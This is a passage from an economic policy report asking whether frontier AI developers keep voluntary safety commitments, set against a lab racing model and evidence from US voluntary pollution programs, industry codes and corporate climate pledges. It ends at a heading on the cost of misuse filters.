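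- Its chance of winning the prize falls by about 1.7 percentage points, which costs it $50 million. (In Gan's contest, a month's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08.)

The total is $55 million, or 2.75% of Larch's stake. In return, the delay makes survival more likely. But Larch is only one of three sources of danger, so its delay brings just a third of the improvement that a month's delay by all three would bring. Larch will therefore accept the month only if a delay by everyone would improve the odds of survival by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. This is Gan's "hurdle". In general,

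hurdle = Nr + k(N − 1)p

where N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate. The strength of the contest, k, is 0.075 here. The letter p, which stood for the chance of a law in the pollution models, is now the prize's share of the industry's total value, or $3 billion out of $6 billion.

Of the 8.3 points, 0.25 is ordinary discounting, 0.50 arises because Larch ignores the safety its delay gives the other two labs, and 7.5 arises because delay lowers Larch's chance of winning the prize. If a common rule delayed all three labs equally, their chances of winning would not change and together they would count all of the danger to themselves, so the hurdle would fall to 0.25%. Racing labs therefore turn down delays that would benefit them jointly by up to 33 times what they would lose by waiting, before counting any harm to the rest of the world.

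The gap has large effects in Gan's calculations:

| | Three labs racing | Three labs, no prize for speed | Common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hurdle, % a month** | 8.3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| **Computing spent on capability** | 50% | 0.33% | 0.06% |
| **Length of takeoff period** | 18 months | 55 months | 69 months |
| **Chance of catastrophe** | 75% | 12% | 6% |

With two labs, the hurdle falls to 5.0% and the risk to 53%. With four, the hurdle rises to 10.6%, and the labs put as much computing power as they can into capability.

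Gan then models one lab slowing down alone. If it cuts its capability research to the level set by the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the common rule would achieve. Milder restraint by one lab achieves a similar share, 28% to 30%. Most of the drop comes from the lab's own cut, since one lab causes a third of the danger. If its rivals had not cut back at all, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%.

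Requiring more safety research doesn't slow the labs either. In Gan's model, making every lab devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5% lowers the risk from 75% to 53.6%. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to 4.1%. The results differ partly because, without the speed rule, the labs respond by racing faster, raising their capability research from 50% to 75%. With better protection, each month of delay prevents less harm, so the labs are less willing to wait. They also race faster when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels 26% to 34% of the improvement.

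Gan applies these results to the White House accord of September 2026, which covers controls and audits but lets each company choose its speed. The hurdle stays at 8.3%, so in the model the accord doesn't slow the race. Audits could still reduce the danger by getting companies to put more effort into safety, within the limits of the 25% case. A law based on the accord would make the audits compulsory, but companies would still choose their speed.

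Labs would also slow down as much as under a common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, so none would gain by going faster. Each lab's research would advance the shared frontier, and the lab would have to take into account all the danger it caused. Gan admits that in practice labs publish late and keep some research secret, and that what they publish reaches foreign rivals too.

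### How far to trust the numbers

Gan assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability, then chose the strength of the contest, k, to produce that result rather than measuring it. At that speed, a month's delay by all three labs is worth 8.3%. Discounting and the shared danger explain 0.75 percentage points of this, and the rest is attributed to the prize. If developers race because their founders are impatient or think the danger is small, this method would still attribute the racing to the prize. The finding that the prize accounts for about 94% of the gap between the two hurdles is therefore mostly a product of the assumptions, as Gan largely acknowledges.

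The results also depend on the discount rate. Gan uses 3% a year, which is low for a risky company. At 12%, the hurdle under a common rule would be 1% a month. The racing hurdle would stay at 8.3%, because Gan's method ties it to the assumed speed, but the prize would account for only about 5.3 percentage points of it. The racing hurdle would then be about 8 times the hurdle under a common rule, down from 33 times.

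Assuming a lower chance of catastrophe changes the results more. If the chance at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the racing hurdle is 1.7% a month, about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. Removing the prize then closes 69% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, down from 91%. Both percentages assume that the prize is removed first. If the labs already count all of the danger they cause, removing the prize closes only 39% of the gap in the 75% case and 20% in the 25% case. Below a risk of about 12%, ordinary discounting and each lab's disregard for the danger it causes the other two would make the labs race at least as fast as Gan assumes, even with no prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10% for catastrophe, which are below that threshold, although he argues that the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher.

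The model holds safety effort fixed, so it can't show whether competition makes developers spend less on safety. If developers could choose, they would move all the computing power they use to serve customers into safety, because serving customers earns them nothing in the model. The argument that competition reduces safety spending rests on the other models, in which safety directly reduces speed or performance. Some safeguards, such as a filter added to a finished AI system, may slow development very little, and none of these models gives a strong reason to expect developers to drop them in a race.

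The missing revenue also undermines the 25% case, in which labs put 25% of their computing power into safety and 75% into capability, leaving none for customers. A real company would stop well short of that, so the offset from faster racing should be smaller than Gan calculates. The direction of the offset seems more secure, because it also appears in milder cases where the labs still have computing power to spare. The 69-month slowdown under a common rule is equally hard to take literally. A company that slowed down could sell the computing power it saved, but it would also wait longer for better products, so the net effect on its hurdle could go either way. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) includes customers, but only for a single regulated lab with no rivals.

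Gan claims that a voluntary pledge on speed would collapse, but the labs in his model choose a constant level of research and stick to it, so they can't punish a rival that speeds up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can punish rivals, and a pledge may hold if the danger is high enough and cheating is detected quickly. The models also disagree about how rivals respond to one firm's restraint. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect them to slow down. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large enough compared with the rest of a company's value, and by speeding up if it is smaller. His baseline is exactly on the boundary between the two. Gan's three labs are equally dangerous, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model the danger depends only on the leader, so a pause by the firm in second place doesn't improve safety at the time.

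The conclusion that restraint by one lab achieves less than the same restraint by all labs is much more robust. It requires only that the other labs are also dangerous and don't slow down to match. Even without the numbers, the form of the hurdle shows that a delay is harder to accept when there are more labs, the prize is larger, and a head start does more to win it. All three difficulties apply to a conditional pause.

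Competition can even raise spending on safety when AI mistakes harm customers. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider selling to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The agencies bear the losses from their chatbots' mistakes, and competition leads them to invest more in preventing those mistakes than would maximize the industry's profits. The provider, however, may invest too little because it can't charge for the full value of a safer model. The results cover everyday errors, not catastrophes, so they give much more reason to expect developers to keep promises about reliability than promises about bioweapons.

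## Evidence from government-sponsored pollution programs

The economic models predict that firms will keep promises that cost little and drop those that cost more than they bring in. Voluntary pollution programs in the United States offer a way to test this. In the 1990s, federal agencies began asking companies to cut pollution that the law still allowed, and economists later studied whether participating companies polluted less than they would have otherwise.

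### The 33/50 program

In early 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including solvents such as benzene and toluene and metals such as lead and mercury. The national goal was a 33% cut from 1988 levels by 1992 and a 50% cut by 1995. A company joined by writing a letter. It could choose its own target, or none, and faced no penalty for missing the target or dropping out. Participants received public recognition and some technical advice.

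EPA could check the results of its 33/50 program because a 1986 law already required factories to report their releases of more than 300 chemicals every year. The data on 33/50 are unusually good because most voluntary programs rely on whatever their members choose to report.

The EPA's 33/50 program succeeded by its official measure. According to the agency's closing report (EPA 1999), releases of the 17 targeted chemicals fell from 1,496 million pounds in 1988 to 748 million in 1994, meeting the final goal of a 50% cut a year early. The nearly 1,300 companies that joined were only 13% of those eligible, but they had produced more than 60% of the 1988 releases. Between 1990 and 1995, releases of the targeted chemicals fell by 47%, compared with 25% for other chemicals in the same reporting system.

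But the program began three years after its baseline. Releases had already fallen 15% by 1990, before EPA invited any companies to join. By the end of 1991 they had fallen 32%, nearly meeting the first goal, although EPA had written to the largest polluters only that March and to most other companies in July. Mazurek, in *Government-Sponsored Voluntary Programs for Firms*, reports that the cut by 1994 was 51% from the original baseline but 28% from a 1991 baseline.

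EPA also broke the figures down by what each company had promised:

| | Companies | Releases in 1988, million pounds | Change, 1988–90 | Change, 1990–95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Joined and met its pledge** | 593 | 675 | −22% | −65% |
| **Joined and missed its pledge** | 186 | 104 | −15% | +1% |
| **Joined without a pledge EPA could measure** | 515 | 156 | −17% | −49% |
| **Did not join** | 8,873 | 562 | −7% | −36% |

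The companies that met their pledges had made 47% of the promised cuts before the program began. Those that missed their pledges had made all their cuts before it began, and released slightly more pollution in 1995 than in 1990.

### What would have happened anyway

Companies that joined the program cut their releases by 55% between 1990 and 1995, and the others cut theirs by 36%. The program may not have caused the difference, because the joiners had already been cutting almost three times as fast as the others before 1991. If companies that already plan to clean up are the most likely to join, members will look better than non-members even if the program does nothing. Removing this selection effect requires knowing what the members would have released if they had never joined (the counterfactual), which nobody can observe.

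Suppose a factory releases 100 tons in 1988, 80 in 1991, when it joins a program, and 50 in 1995. Another factory stays out and goes from 100 to 95 to 80 over the same years. The first factory was replacing old equipment anyway, and would have got down to 54 tons by 1995 without the program. An agency could credit the program with any of four amounts:

- 50 tons, counting from 1988.
- 30 tons, counting from 1991.
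- 15 tons, after subtracting the 15 tons that the other factory cut without joining.
- 4 tons, which is the true effect.

The right answer depends entirely on the figure of 54 tons, which describes something that never happened. Researchers have to estimate it.

Companies had several other reasons to cut releases of the 33/50 chemicals. Two of the 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer, and the United States banned their production from 1996 under an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol. Releases of those two fell by 86% between 1990 and 1995. Releases of the other 15 fell by 40%, still well above the 25% fall for chemicals outside the program. EPA had also announced plans to regulate most of the 17 under the Clean Air Act (Coglianese and Nash, 2016, *Motivating Without Mandates*), so some members may have been preparing for regulation, as the regulatory-threat model predicts.

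The reporting law itself put pressure on companies. Arora and Cason (*Resources*, 1994) report that when the first figures came out, the chemical company Monsanto discovered it was one of the country's largest polluters and promised to cut its toxic air releases by 90% by the end of 1992. Other companies approached EPA after citizen groups named the worst polluters in a full-page newspaper advertisement. Some of these companies would presumably have made cuts even without an EPA program.

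### Studies of the program's effect

In the first major attempt to isolate the program's effect, *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Khanna and Damon (1999) corrected for selection and found that joining led to a statistically significant fall in releases in the American chemical industry between 1991 and 1993. Later authors disagree about the size of the fall. Coglianese and Nash give about 28%, while Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, put it below 19%. The result may also owe a lot to the Montreal Protocol. Gamper-Rabindran, whose work Coglianese and Nash describe, found that the benefit in the chemical industry disappeared once she excluded the two ozone-depleting chemicals.

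Innes and Sam found a much larger effect. Joining lowered releases by over 45% of the members' 1990 average. They followed 319 manufacturing firms from 1989 to 1995, weighting each chemical by its toxicity, and estimated how likely each firm was to join from its size, releases, past inspections and other traits. A firm that joined despite a low estimate may have had an unrecorded reason, such as a manager who cared about pollution and might have cut releases anyway. They corrected for such reasons when comparing each firm's releases over time.

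Between 70% and 85% of that effect came in 1992, the first full year. Firms may have made the easiest cuts first, or they may have signed up when they already had cuts on the way. The correction is supposed to account for the second possibility but may not do so completely.

Members also benefited from less regulatory scrutiny, according to Innes and Sam, who estimated that by 1995 joining had reduced inspections by 26% to 37%, depending on the method, and the chance of an enforcement action by 44%. EPA had officially said that members would get no such relief, and Arora and Cason found no sign of it in the fines the agency proposed under one law in 1993. But if Innes and Sam are right, even the most favorable result doesn't show what firms do for good publicity alone.

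Two studies reached the opposite conclusion. In one of them, *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, Vidovic and Khanna (2007) examined invited firms from 19 industry groups and attributed the decline between 1991 and 1995 to a trend unrelated to the program.

When a parent company joined the program, some of its factories made their own commitments to EPA and others didn't. In their second study, *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, Vidovic and Khanna (2011) compared 126 factories that made commitments with 1,908 that didn't, all owned by 197 member companies. Between 1991 and 1995, releases fell by 46% in the first group and 43% in the second. After adjusting for size, earlier releases, local regulation and other differences, they concluded that the commitments had no effect on releases.

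This is weaker evidence against the program than it sounds. One of Vidovic and Khanna's three main models showed a significant fall in releases. The other two estimated a fall of roughly 40%, but their margins of error were so wide that the true figure could be zero. The comparison factories also belonged to companies that had promised cuts, so the program could have lowered releases in both groups. Vidovic and Khanna partly addressed this problem by repeating the analysis on 8,583 factories, including those of companies that never joined, and again found no significant effect.

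The choice of firms seems to affect the results about as much as the choice of statistical method. Among the publicly traded companies in Vidovic and Khanna's 2011 sample, members cut their releases by 42% from 1991 to 1995 and non-members by 44%. Among all the companies in EPA's data, members cut theirs by 42% and non-members by 30%. A researcher who starts with the publicly traded sample will have a hard time finding any effect, however good the method.

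More recent work leans toward the program having done something. Bi and Khanna's *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) found that releases fell significantly faster at participating factories, although the effect weakened when they used company-level membership. Zhang and Khanna (2020), in *Public Pressure and the Heterogeneous Effects of Voluntary Pollution Abatement*, suggest that an average hides two kinds of member. Among factories that joined in the first year, the heavier polluters released 55% less than they would have done outside the program, while the lighter ones released more than twice as much. Their explanation is that outsiders watched the big polluters closely after they joined, while the small ones could enjoy the good name and relax. (They did not find the increase among lighter polluters when they included factories that joined later.)

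The 33/50 program probably reduced pollution. Pollution from the targeted chemicals fell faster than pollution from others, even excluding the two ozone-depleting ones, and several careful studies found an effect. The reduction could be anywhere from very little to about half, but it was certainly smaller than the official figures suggest.

### After the program ended

EPA closed 33/50 at the end of 1995, ending the recognition that members had been getting. Releases of the 17 chemicals still fell by another 11% the following year, while releases of other chemicals hardly changed. This suggests that members had not been cutting releases only for the recognition.

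Hoang, McGuire and Prakash (2016), in *Is there Life after Death?*, followed about 20,000 factories until 2013. They estimated that 33/50 members cut toxicity-weighted releases by as much as 66% during the program and by another 20% to 30% afterwards. These are the most favorable estimates of any study here. But members were mostly larger companies, and over such a long period they may have differed from non-members in ways unrelated to the program.

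The same three researchers then examined which practices had lasted, using data on about 12,000 plants (McGuire, Hoang and Prakash, 2018, *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution*). They distinguished between preventing waste and managing it afterwards by recycling, recovering or treating it. During the program, members did more of both than other plants. After it ended, members stayed ahead only in managing waste, and they relied more on treatment than before. The 2016 paper, by contrast, found that their lead in preventing waste also lasted, though it faded with time.

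The EPA had wanted companies to prevent waste, so this was a mixed result. One likely reason is that a plant that already owns treatment equipment pays only for its upkeep, whereas finding new ways to avoid waste takes effort every year. But McGuire and colleagues counted practices and didn't measure spending, so the difference in cost is a guess.

### Lighting, energy and climate

Members of Green Lights, which EPA also started in 1991, committed to much less. They agreed to install efficient lighting only where the savings would cover the cost. According to Mazurek, EPA reported returns of up to 50% and total energy savings of $100 million a year among about 2,300 participants.

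Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, doubted that Green Lights deserved all the credit for its participants' emissions cuts. They found that 593 participants made, sold or installed lighting products and would probably have upgraded anyway, though these companies accounted for only about 6% of the cuts. A more serious problem is that 43% of commercial floor space had energy-saving lighting features before Green Lights was under way. Many building owners had evidently recognized the savings without EPA's help, and nobody knows how many members would have done the same a year or two later.

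Climate Wise, which ran from 1993 until about 2000, asked industrial companies to estimate their greenhouse gas emissions, choose their own ways to reduce them, and report on progress. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih compared members with similar firms that hadn't joined. Membership had little or no effect on fuel use and slightly increased electricity use, according to a *Resources* magazine summary of *Reality Check*, a book Morgenstern and Pizer edited. Some firms may have switched from fuel to electricity to lower the emissions from their own sites. After two years, the researchers found no differences between the two groups.

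The Department of Energy ran a similar program, Climate Challenge, for electric utilities. Coglianese and Nash report that studies by Welch and colleagues and by Delmas and Montes-Sancho found no difference between the emissions cuts of members and non-members. However, there was some evidence that late joiners were free-riding on the contributions of early joiners. If so, an average over all members would understate the early joiners' cuts.

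The Energy Department's voluntary greenhouse gas registry let participants choose what to disclose. Kim and Lyon found that participants reported reductions while their emissions rose. The companies arguably kept their promise, which was only to report something.

Morgenstern and Pizer's book covers seven programs in the United States, Europe and Japan. The estimated effects range from zero to 28%, and 33/50 had the largest. The energy programs typically achieved about 5%, and none achieved more than 10%. Stronger incentives brought in many more members but only slightly increased what each one did. In Denmark, for instance, firms that signed an agreement got back nearly all of a new energy tax, and had to repay the money if they broke it. They still reduced energy use by only 2% to 8%, mostly in the early years.

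### Combining the studies

Darnall and Sides (2008), a meta-analysis, pooled the results of nine studies published between 1999 and 2007, covering more than 30,000 firms. According to EPOnline's *Study: Voluntary Programs Fall Short of Expectations*, firms that stayed out of voluntary programs did 7.7% better than participants, and 24% better than members of programs that let firms monitor themselves. Darnall blamed the lack of outside checks, which lets some members take the credit without doing the work.

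The headline figure combines pollution with such things as recycling and time spent out of compliance with the law, so it doesn't mean that members polluted 7.7% more. It also comes from only nine studies, which covered programs of very different design. Pooling doesn't remove the studies' selection effects. If dirtier firms are more likely to join, as in 33/50, members can do worse than non-members even when a program helps them. The gap between self-monitored members and the rest is more useful because it suggests that checking matters, but firms that accept an outside auditor may have been more careful to begin with.

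In Borck and Coglianese's (2009) framework, which Coglianese and Nash use, a program's effect depends on how many firms join, how much each one changes, and how much the program spills over to firms that stay out. If EPA's workshops also helped non-members cut pollution, comparing them with members would make the program look useless even though it had helped both groups. Arora and Cason saw some early evidence of such spillover in 33/50, where both groups sped up their cuts. Coglianese and Nash consider spillovers weak at best. They conclude that voluntary programs generally have small effects and work best when a government checks what members say they have done and could plausibly regulate them if they fail.

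### Cheap promises and costly ones

None of these studies records what each of a firm's promises cost and whether the firm kept it. Most measure pollution, which doesn't show how much a firm spent to reduce it. The claim that firms keep cheap promises and abandon costly ones therefore rests partly on direct evidence and partly on inference.

The direct evidence covers these programs' financial effects on firms, but not whether firms broke their promises. Green Lights limited its members to profitable upgrades, so their promises were cheap, and members did save energy. Khanna and Damon found that joining 33/50 lowered chemical companies' current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profits. These companies accepted a short-term cost, apparently because it was likely to pay off later. This is evidence against the view that firms promise only what costs them nothing.

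EPA's record of pledges allows a rough test of whether harder promises fail more often. Companies that missed their pledges had promised to cut 52% of their 1988 releases, not much more than the 47% promised by companies that succeeded. But when the program began, they still needed to cut releases by 44% from 1990 levels to meet their pledges, compared with 32% for the successful companies. We would expect this gap if harder promises fail more often, but also if badly run companies start late and finish late. EPA recorded no cost data that could tell us which explanation is right.

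Other evidence depends on assumptions about which measures are expensive. Releases of the program's organic chemicals, mostly solvents, fell by nearly 50% between 1990 and 1995. Releases of metals and cyanide fell by 30%, then rose by about 6% in the year after the program ended. Metals may have been harder to replace, but a one-year rise could be chance, and the decline in organic chemicals includes the two that the Montreal Protocol phased out.

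The promises that firms declined to make provide better evidence. EPA's Performance Track, which required members to go beyond the law in several ways, had about 575 members at its peak, out of hundreds of thousands of eligible facilities. Even among these members, EPA's inspector general found that many had not met their commitments. 33/50 was far easier to join, and EPA's attempt to continue it with stricter entry conditions failed. Firms seem mainly to decline costly promises rather than make and break them, which leaves researchers with few to study.

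The record of these programs gives good reason to expect AI developers to keep promises about things they already do or would soon have done, and to doubt that such promises change much. It also suggests that companies can bear a modest cost when there is a later reward and outsiders can check the results. The 33/50 results probably overstate what a similar program could achieve with frontier developers, because no equivalent of the 1986 reporting law covers the whole industry's safeguards in comparable figures. The programs provide almost no evidence about conditional pauses, since none asked a member to stop selling its main product while its rivals carried on. Even without such a demand, about a quarter of the companies with measurable 33/50 pledges missed them.

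## Evidence from industry codes and corporate climate pledges

Frontier AI developers write most of their safety promises themselves. In that respect they are more like companies that follow their industry's own code or set their own climate targets than like members of an EPA program. According to Nash, American trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and the government distrust or consider inherently unsafe. The best-known code came from chemical manufacturers.

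### The chemical industry's code

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the whole industry's reputation because most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The share of the public with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with a code called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

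The code contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. For instance, it required companies to keep reducing pollution without specifying by how much. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet that requirement by using less paper in its offices. A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

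King and Lenox followed 3,606 American chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, and 160 by 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants. The emissions data came from the same federal reporting system that EPA used for 33/50. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size and type in that year, so a firm improved on this measure only if its plants' emissions fell relative to those of similar plants.

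Members started out dirtier than other firms in the same lines of business and improved more slowly. The yearly difference in improvement was small, about a ninth of a typical year's change in a firm's score, and it lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. But that test relies on the few firms that joined or left partway through.

Total emissions give a clearer comparison. Before 1990, the association's members and other firms cut emissions at about the same rate. After the code began, the average non-member's yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and the average member's by about 2. This gap remained when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms.

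Their explanation is that some firms joined so that they could cite the code as evidence of good practice after an accident or in a lawsuit, which gave them less reason to clean up. Other explanations also fit the data. Members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully, or critics may have turned their attention to firms outside the program. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but there is no sign that Responsible Care made its members reduce theirs further.

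The code seems to have worked better on accidents than on pollution. Data up to 2001 suggest that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants, but prevented between 0.7 and 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, depending on the method. Even the lower figure implies about $180 million a year in avoided losses. An accident can destroy a company's equipment and halt its sales, whereas the benefits of cleaner air go mostly to the neighbors. Because the same firms made both promises, this contrast is some of the best evidence that firms keep promises when doing so is profitable.

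### Ski resorts

American ski resorts adopted a similar code, Sustainable Slopes, in 2000. The National Ski Areas Association's charter referred to "making efforts in all facets of our operations" to use natural resources wisely, and mentioned water, energy, waste, forests and wildlife habitat. The program had 177 member resorts but no outside oversight, no specific performance standards and no sanctions, according to High Country News.

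Some of these efforts, such as installing efficient lighting and snowmaking equipment, save a resort money. But a resort that leaves a forested slope alone gives up the lift tickets it could have sold there and perhaps the chance to build houses nearby.

Rivera, de Leon and Koerber (2006), in *Is greener whiter yet?*, compared members with other resorts over the program's first five years. Members did no better overall, and no better at limiting expansion, controlling pollution or protecting habitat. They did better only at conserving resources, which also cuts costs. This is a correlation, so thrifty resorts may simply have been more likely to join.

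A coalition of environmental groups produced the ratings, and its scorecard gives a lot of weight to expansion. Several of the criteria, which Trellis lists, concern building or clearing on undisturbed land. A more lenient judge might have given members higher overall grades, but that would not change how they compared on each kind of measure. Resorts clearly find expansion attractive. First Tracks Online reported that in one of the coalition's annual surveys, 27 of 84 western resorts had expanded, mostly onto public land, up from six the year before.

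### Do outside audits help?

King and Lenox concluded that a code needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, at least involves outside auditors. To be certified, a company must identify its effects on the environment, set goals, check its progress and correct its failures. The auditor confirms that this system exists, but the standard doesn't limit how much a plant may pollute.

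*Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash 2005) studied over 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution, and found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than the others. A companion paper, *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, found that certification also improved compliance with the law at about 3,700 facilities. These results are better than those of Responsible Care or Sustainable Slopes, but the improvements were small. Coglianese and Nash point out that certified facilities were out of compliance for only about a week less than other facilities.

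The chemical industry later provided a more direct test of audits. From 2005, Responsible Care required its members to obtain outside certification modeled on ISO 14001. If audits explain why ISO 14001 did better, members' emissions should have fallen faster than those of other chemical plants. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) compared the two groups from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant change, and the published version (2019) reached the same conclusion. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) covered 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents.

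A selection effect might explain why the same kind of audit failed here, since companies choose to seek an ISO 14001 certificate, while Responsible Care required all its members to be certified. There may also have been less left to do. Vidovic and colleagues note that laws and regulations covered 75% of the code's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988. The auditors also examined management systems rather than emissions, so a plant could pass without polluting any less.

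Who pays the auditor also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. In *Truth telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that this arrangement encouraged false reports. Independent audits were more accurate, and factories responded to them by polluting less. A promise to accept outside audits could therefore constrain a company a great deal or hardly at all, depending on what the auditors measure and whether the company can replace them.

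### Climate targets that expired

Many large companies have promised to cut their carbon emissions by a certain date. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, looked at 1,041 firms whose targets ended in 2020. Of these, 88 (9%) missed their targets, 320 (31%) had targets that disappeared, and the other 633 (61%) met theirs. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), Finnair, for example, stopped mentioning its 2020 target when the year arrived, and had by then set new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

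The firms that failed faced almost no penalty. The media covered only three of the 88 failures, and Lu (2025) and her coauthors found no significant reaction in the stock market. A firm that quietly drops a target probably has even less to fear. Firms chose their own targets, many of them modest, and the pandemic cut travel and industrial output in the year the targets were due, which may help explain why 61% succeeded despite such weak penalties. We can't tell from the study how many firms would have met a demanding target in a normal year.

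Since then, the politics have become much less favorable, especially in the United States, where the Trump administration has attacked climate-conscious investing and moved to weaken environmental laws. According to a study described in Insurance Journal's *Most Corporate Climate Transition Plans Aren't Credible, Study Finds* (2025), political backlash has weakened companies' momentum. Yet most companies have not withdrawn their targets. Net Zero Climate's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) found that the number of net zero targets was still growing and that reversals "remain the exception". In 2025, 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target, although Tonello (2026), in *Emission Impossible*, warns that many of these targets are at risk.

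These findings are compatible. Keeping a 2050 target on its website costs a company nothing, and withdrawing it would attract attention. Meeting the target is expensive, but the company can postpone that spending for years without formally breaking its promise.

### A banking alliance and an oil company

Banks gave up a joint climate promise before most of their individual ones. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which the United Nations helped set up in 2021, committed its members to align their lending with net zero emissions by 2050. The six largest American banks left in December 2024 and January 2025, while Republican officials were accusing such alliances of breaking antitrust law. The remaining members relaxed the rules in April 2025 and voted in October to end the alliance as a membership body. Most of the American banks that left said they would keep pursuing their own climate goals.

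Leaving had few downsides for these banks and reduced their legal and political risk. They faced pressure from officials for doing too much, whereas in the economic models governments support voluntary promises by threatening a law if firms do too little. Joint promises are particularly vulnerable to such pressure because an agreement among competitors can raise antitrust questions that a single firm's policy doesn't. King and Lenox also mention antitrust rules as one reason the chemical association had trouble penalizing its members.

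The oil company BP made a much more expensive promise. In 2020 it said that by 2030 it would produce 40% less oil and gas than in 2019, or about a million barrels a day less. At $60 a barrel, that much oil brings in about $22 billion a year, though BP's figure included gas, which usually sells for less. In February 2023, after a year of high energy prices and record profits, BP reduced the planned cut to 25%. In February 2025 it abandoned the cut, planned to increase production, and lowered its planned spending on low-carbon energy by more than $5 billion a year. It kept a 2030 target for emissions from its own operations.

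BP's pledge to cut production is the closest parallel here to a conditional pause, since it meant selling less of its main product while its rivals carried on. BP weakened the pledge after two and a half years and dropped it within five. Higher prices had made each unsold barrel more valuable, and investors complained that BP's shares were doing worse than its competitors'. This is only one case, and BP could argue that its rivals would have supplied the oil anyway, as an AI developer could argue about a pause.

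### From polluters to AI developers

The environmental record suggests that firms keep promises that save money, make modest efforts where outsiders can check the results, and eventually abandon promises to give up sales. But AI developers differ from polluters in several ways, some of which may make them more likely to keep their promises and others less likely.

King and Lenox doubted that their study could be repeated in many other industries, and AI safeguards are harder to measure than pollution. A developer that neglects its filters or the security of its model weights is less likely to get caught than a polluter, so we should expect developers to keep promises about these safeguards less reliably. A promise to delay a release is partly an exception, because anyone can see whether a model is on sale, but the developer usually decides whether the model is dangerous enough to require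 a delay.

A pause also puts a developer's lead at risk, whereas pollution control usually takes only a small share of a firm's revenue. Even for pollution, Morgenstern and Pizer wrote in *Resources* that they found it hard to recommend voluntary programs where a government wants major changes in behavior. A pause is therefore less likely to survive than the environmental record suggests, but this concern applies much less to promises that demand little of a developer, such as publishing a framework.

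Frontier developers, however, are few and closely watched. Journalists and researchers can read every version of a dozen safety frameworks, whereas a thousand companies can let their climate targets lapse without anyone noticing. This scrutiny should make developers more likely to keep promises with a visible outcome, or at least to announce when they change them. It helps less with promises that outsiders can't check. Well-known chemical companies were more likely than others to join Responsible Care, but its members improved no faster than other firms.

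A small group can also find it easier to cooperate, as American nuclear utilities did after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants, and the political scientist Joseph Rees judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. But King and Lenox note that the utilities had advantages besides their small number. Regulation limited competition between them, and the institute could turn to a government regulator. The institute twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. AI developers are also few, but they compete much harder, and a small number of rivals may restrain one another only if something else limits the rewards of getting ahead.

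The people who run AI developers also say they fear the technology. King and Lenox contrast fishermen with chemical companies. Fishermen who catch too many fish ruin their own livelihood, while a chemical company suffers from its pollution mainly through its reputation, which it can also protect with good publicity. AI developers are more like the fishermen in this respect, because they would be among the victims if AI caused a catastrophe. This should make them willing to spend more on safeguards than a chemical company would on clean air.

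The leaders' fear has a less certain effect on pauses. A developer may doubt that pausing alone would prevent a disaster, just as one fisherman who stops fishing doesn't save the fish if the other boats stay out. For tests and misuse safeguards, the leaders' fear and public attention could roughly make up for the lack of good measurements, which would make the environmental record a fair guide. For pauses, that record is probably too optimistic, because a pause certainly costs much more and fear may not help.

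## What misuse safeguards cost in deployed products

Misuse safeguards use computing power and reduce sales. Filters can also slow answers down, and staff have to review flagged conversations and handle appeals. Developers have published good figures on computing, patchy ones on requests blocked by mistake, and almost none on lost customers, which may be the largest cost.

Most of the published figures on these costs come from Anthropic, which has described its filters in research papers and its business risks in an investor prospectus filed in October 2026. Some of its safeguards have been strict enough to make customers complain, so they may cost more than its rivals' do.

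### The computing cost of a filter

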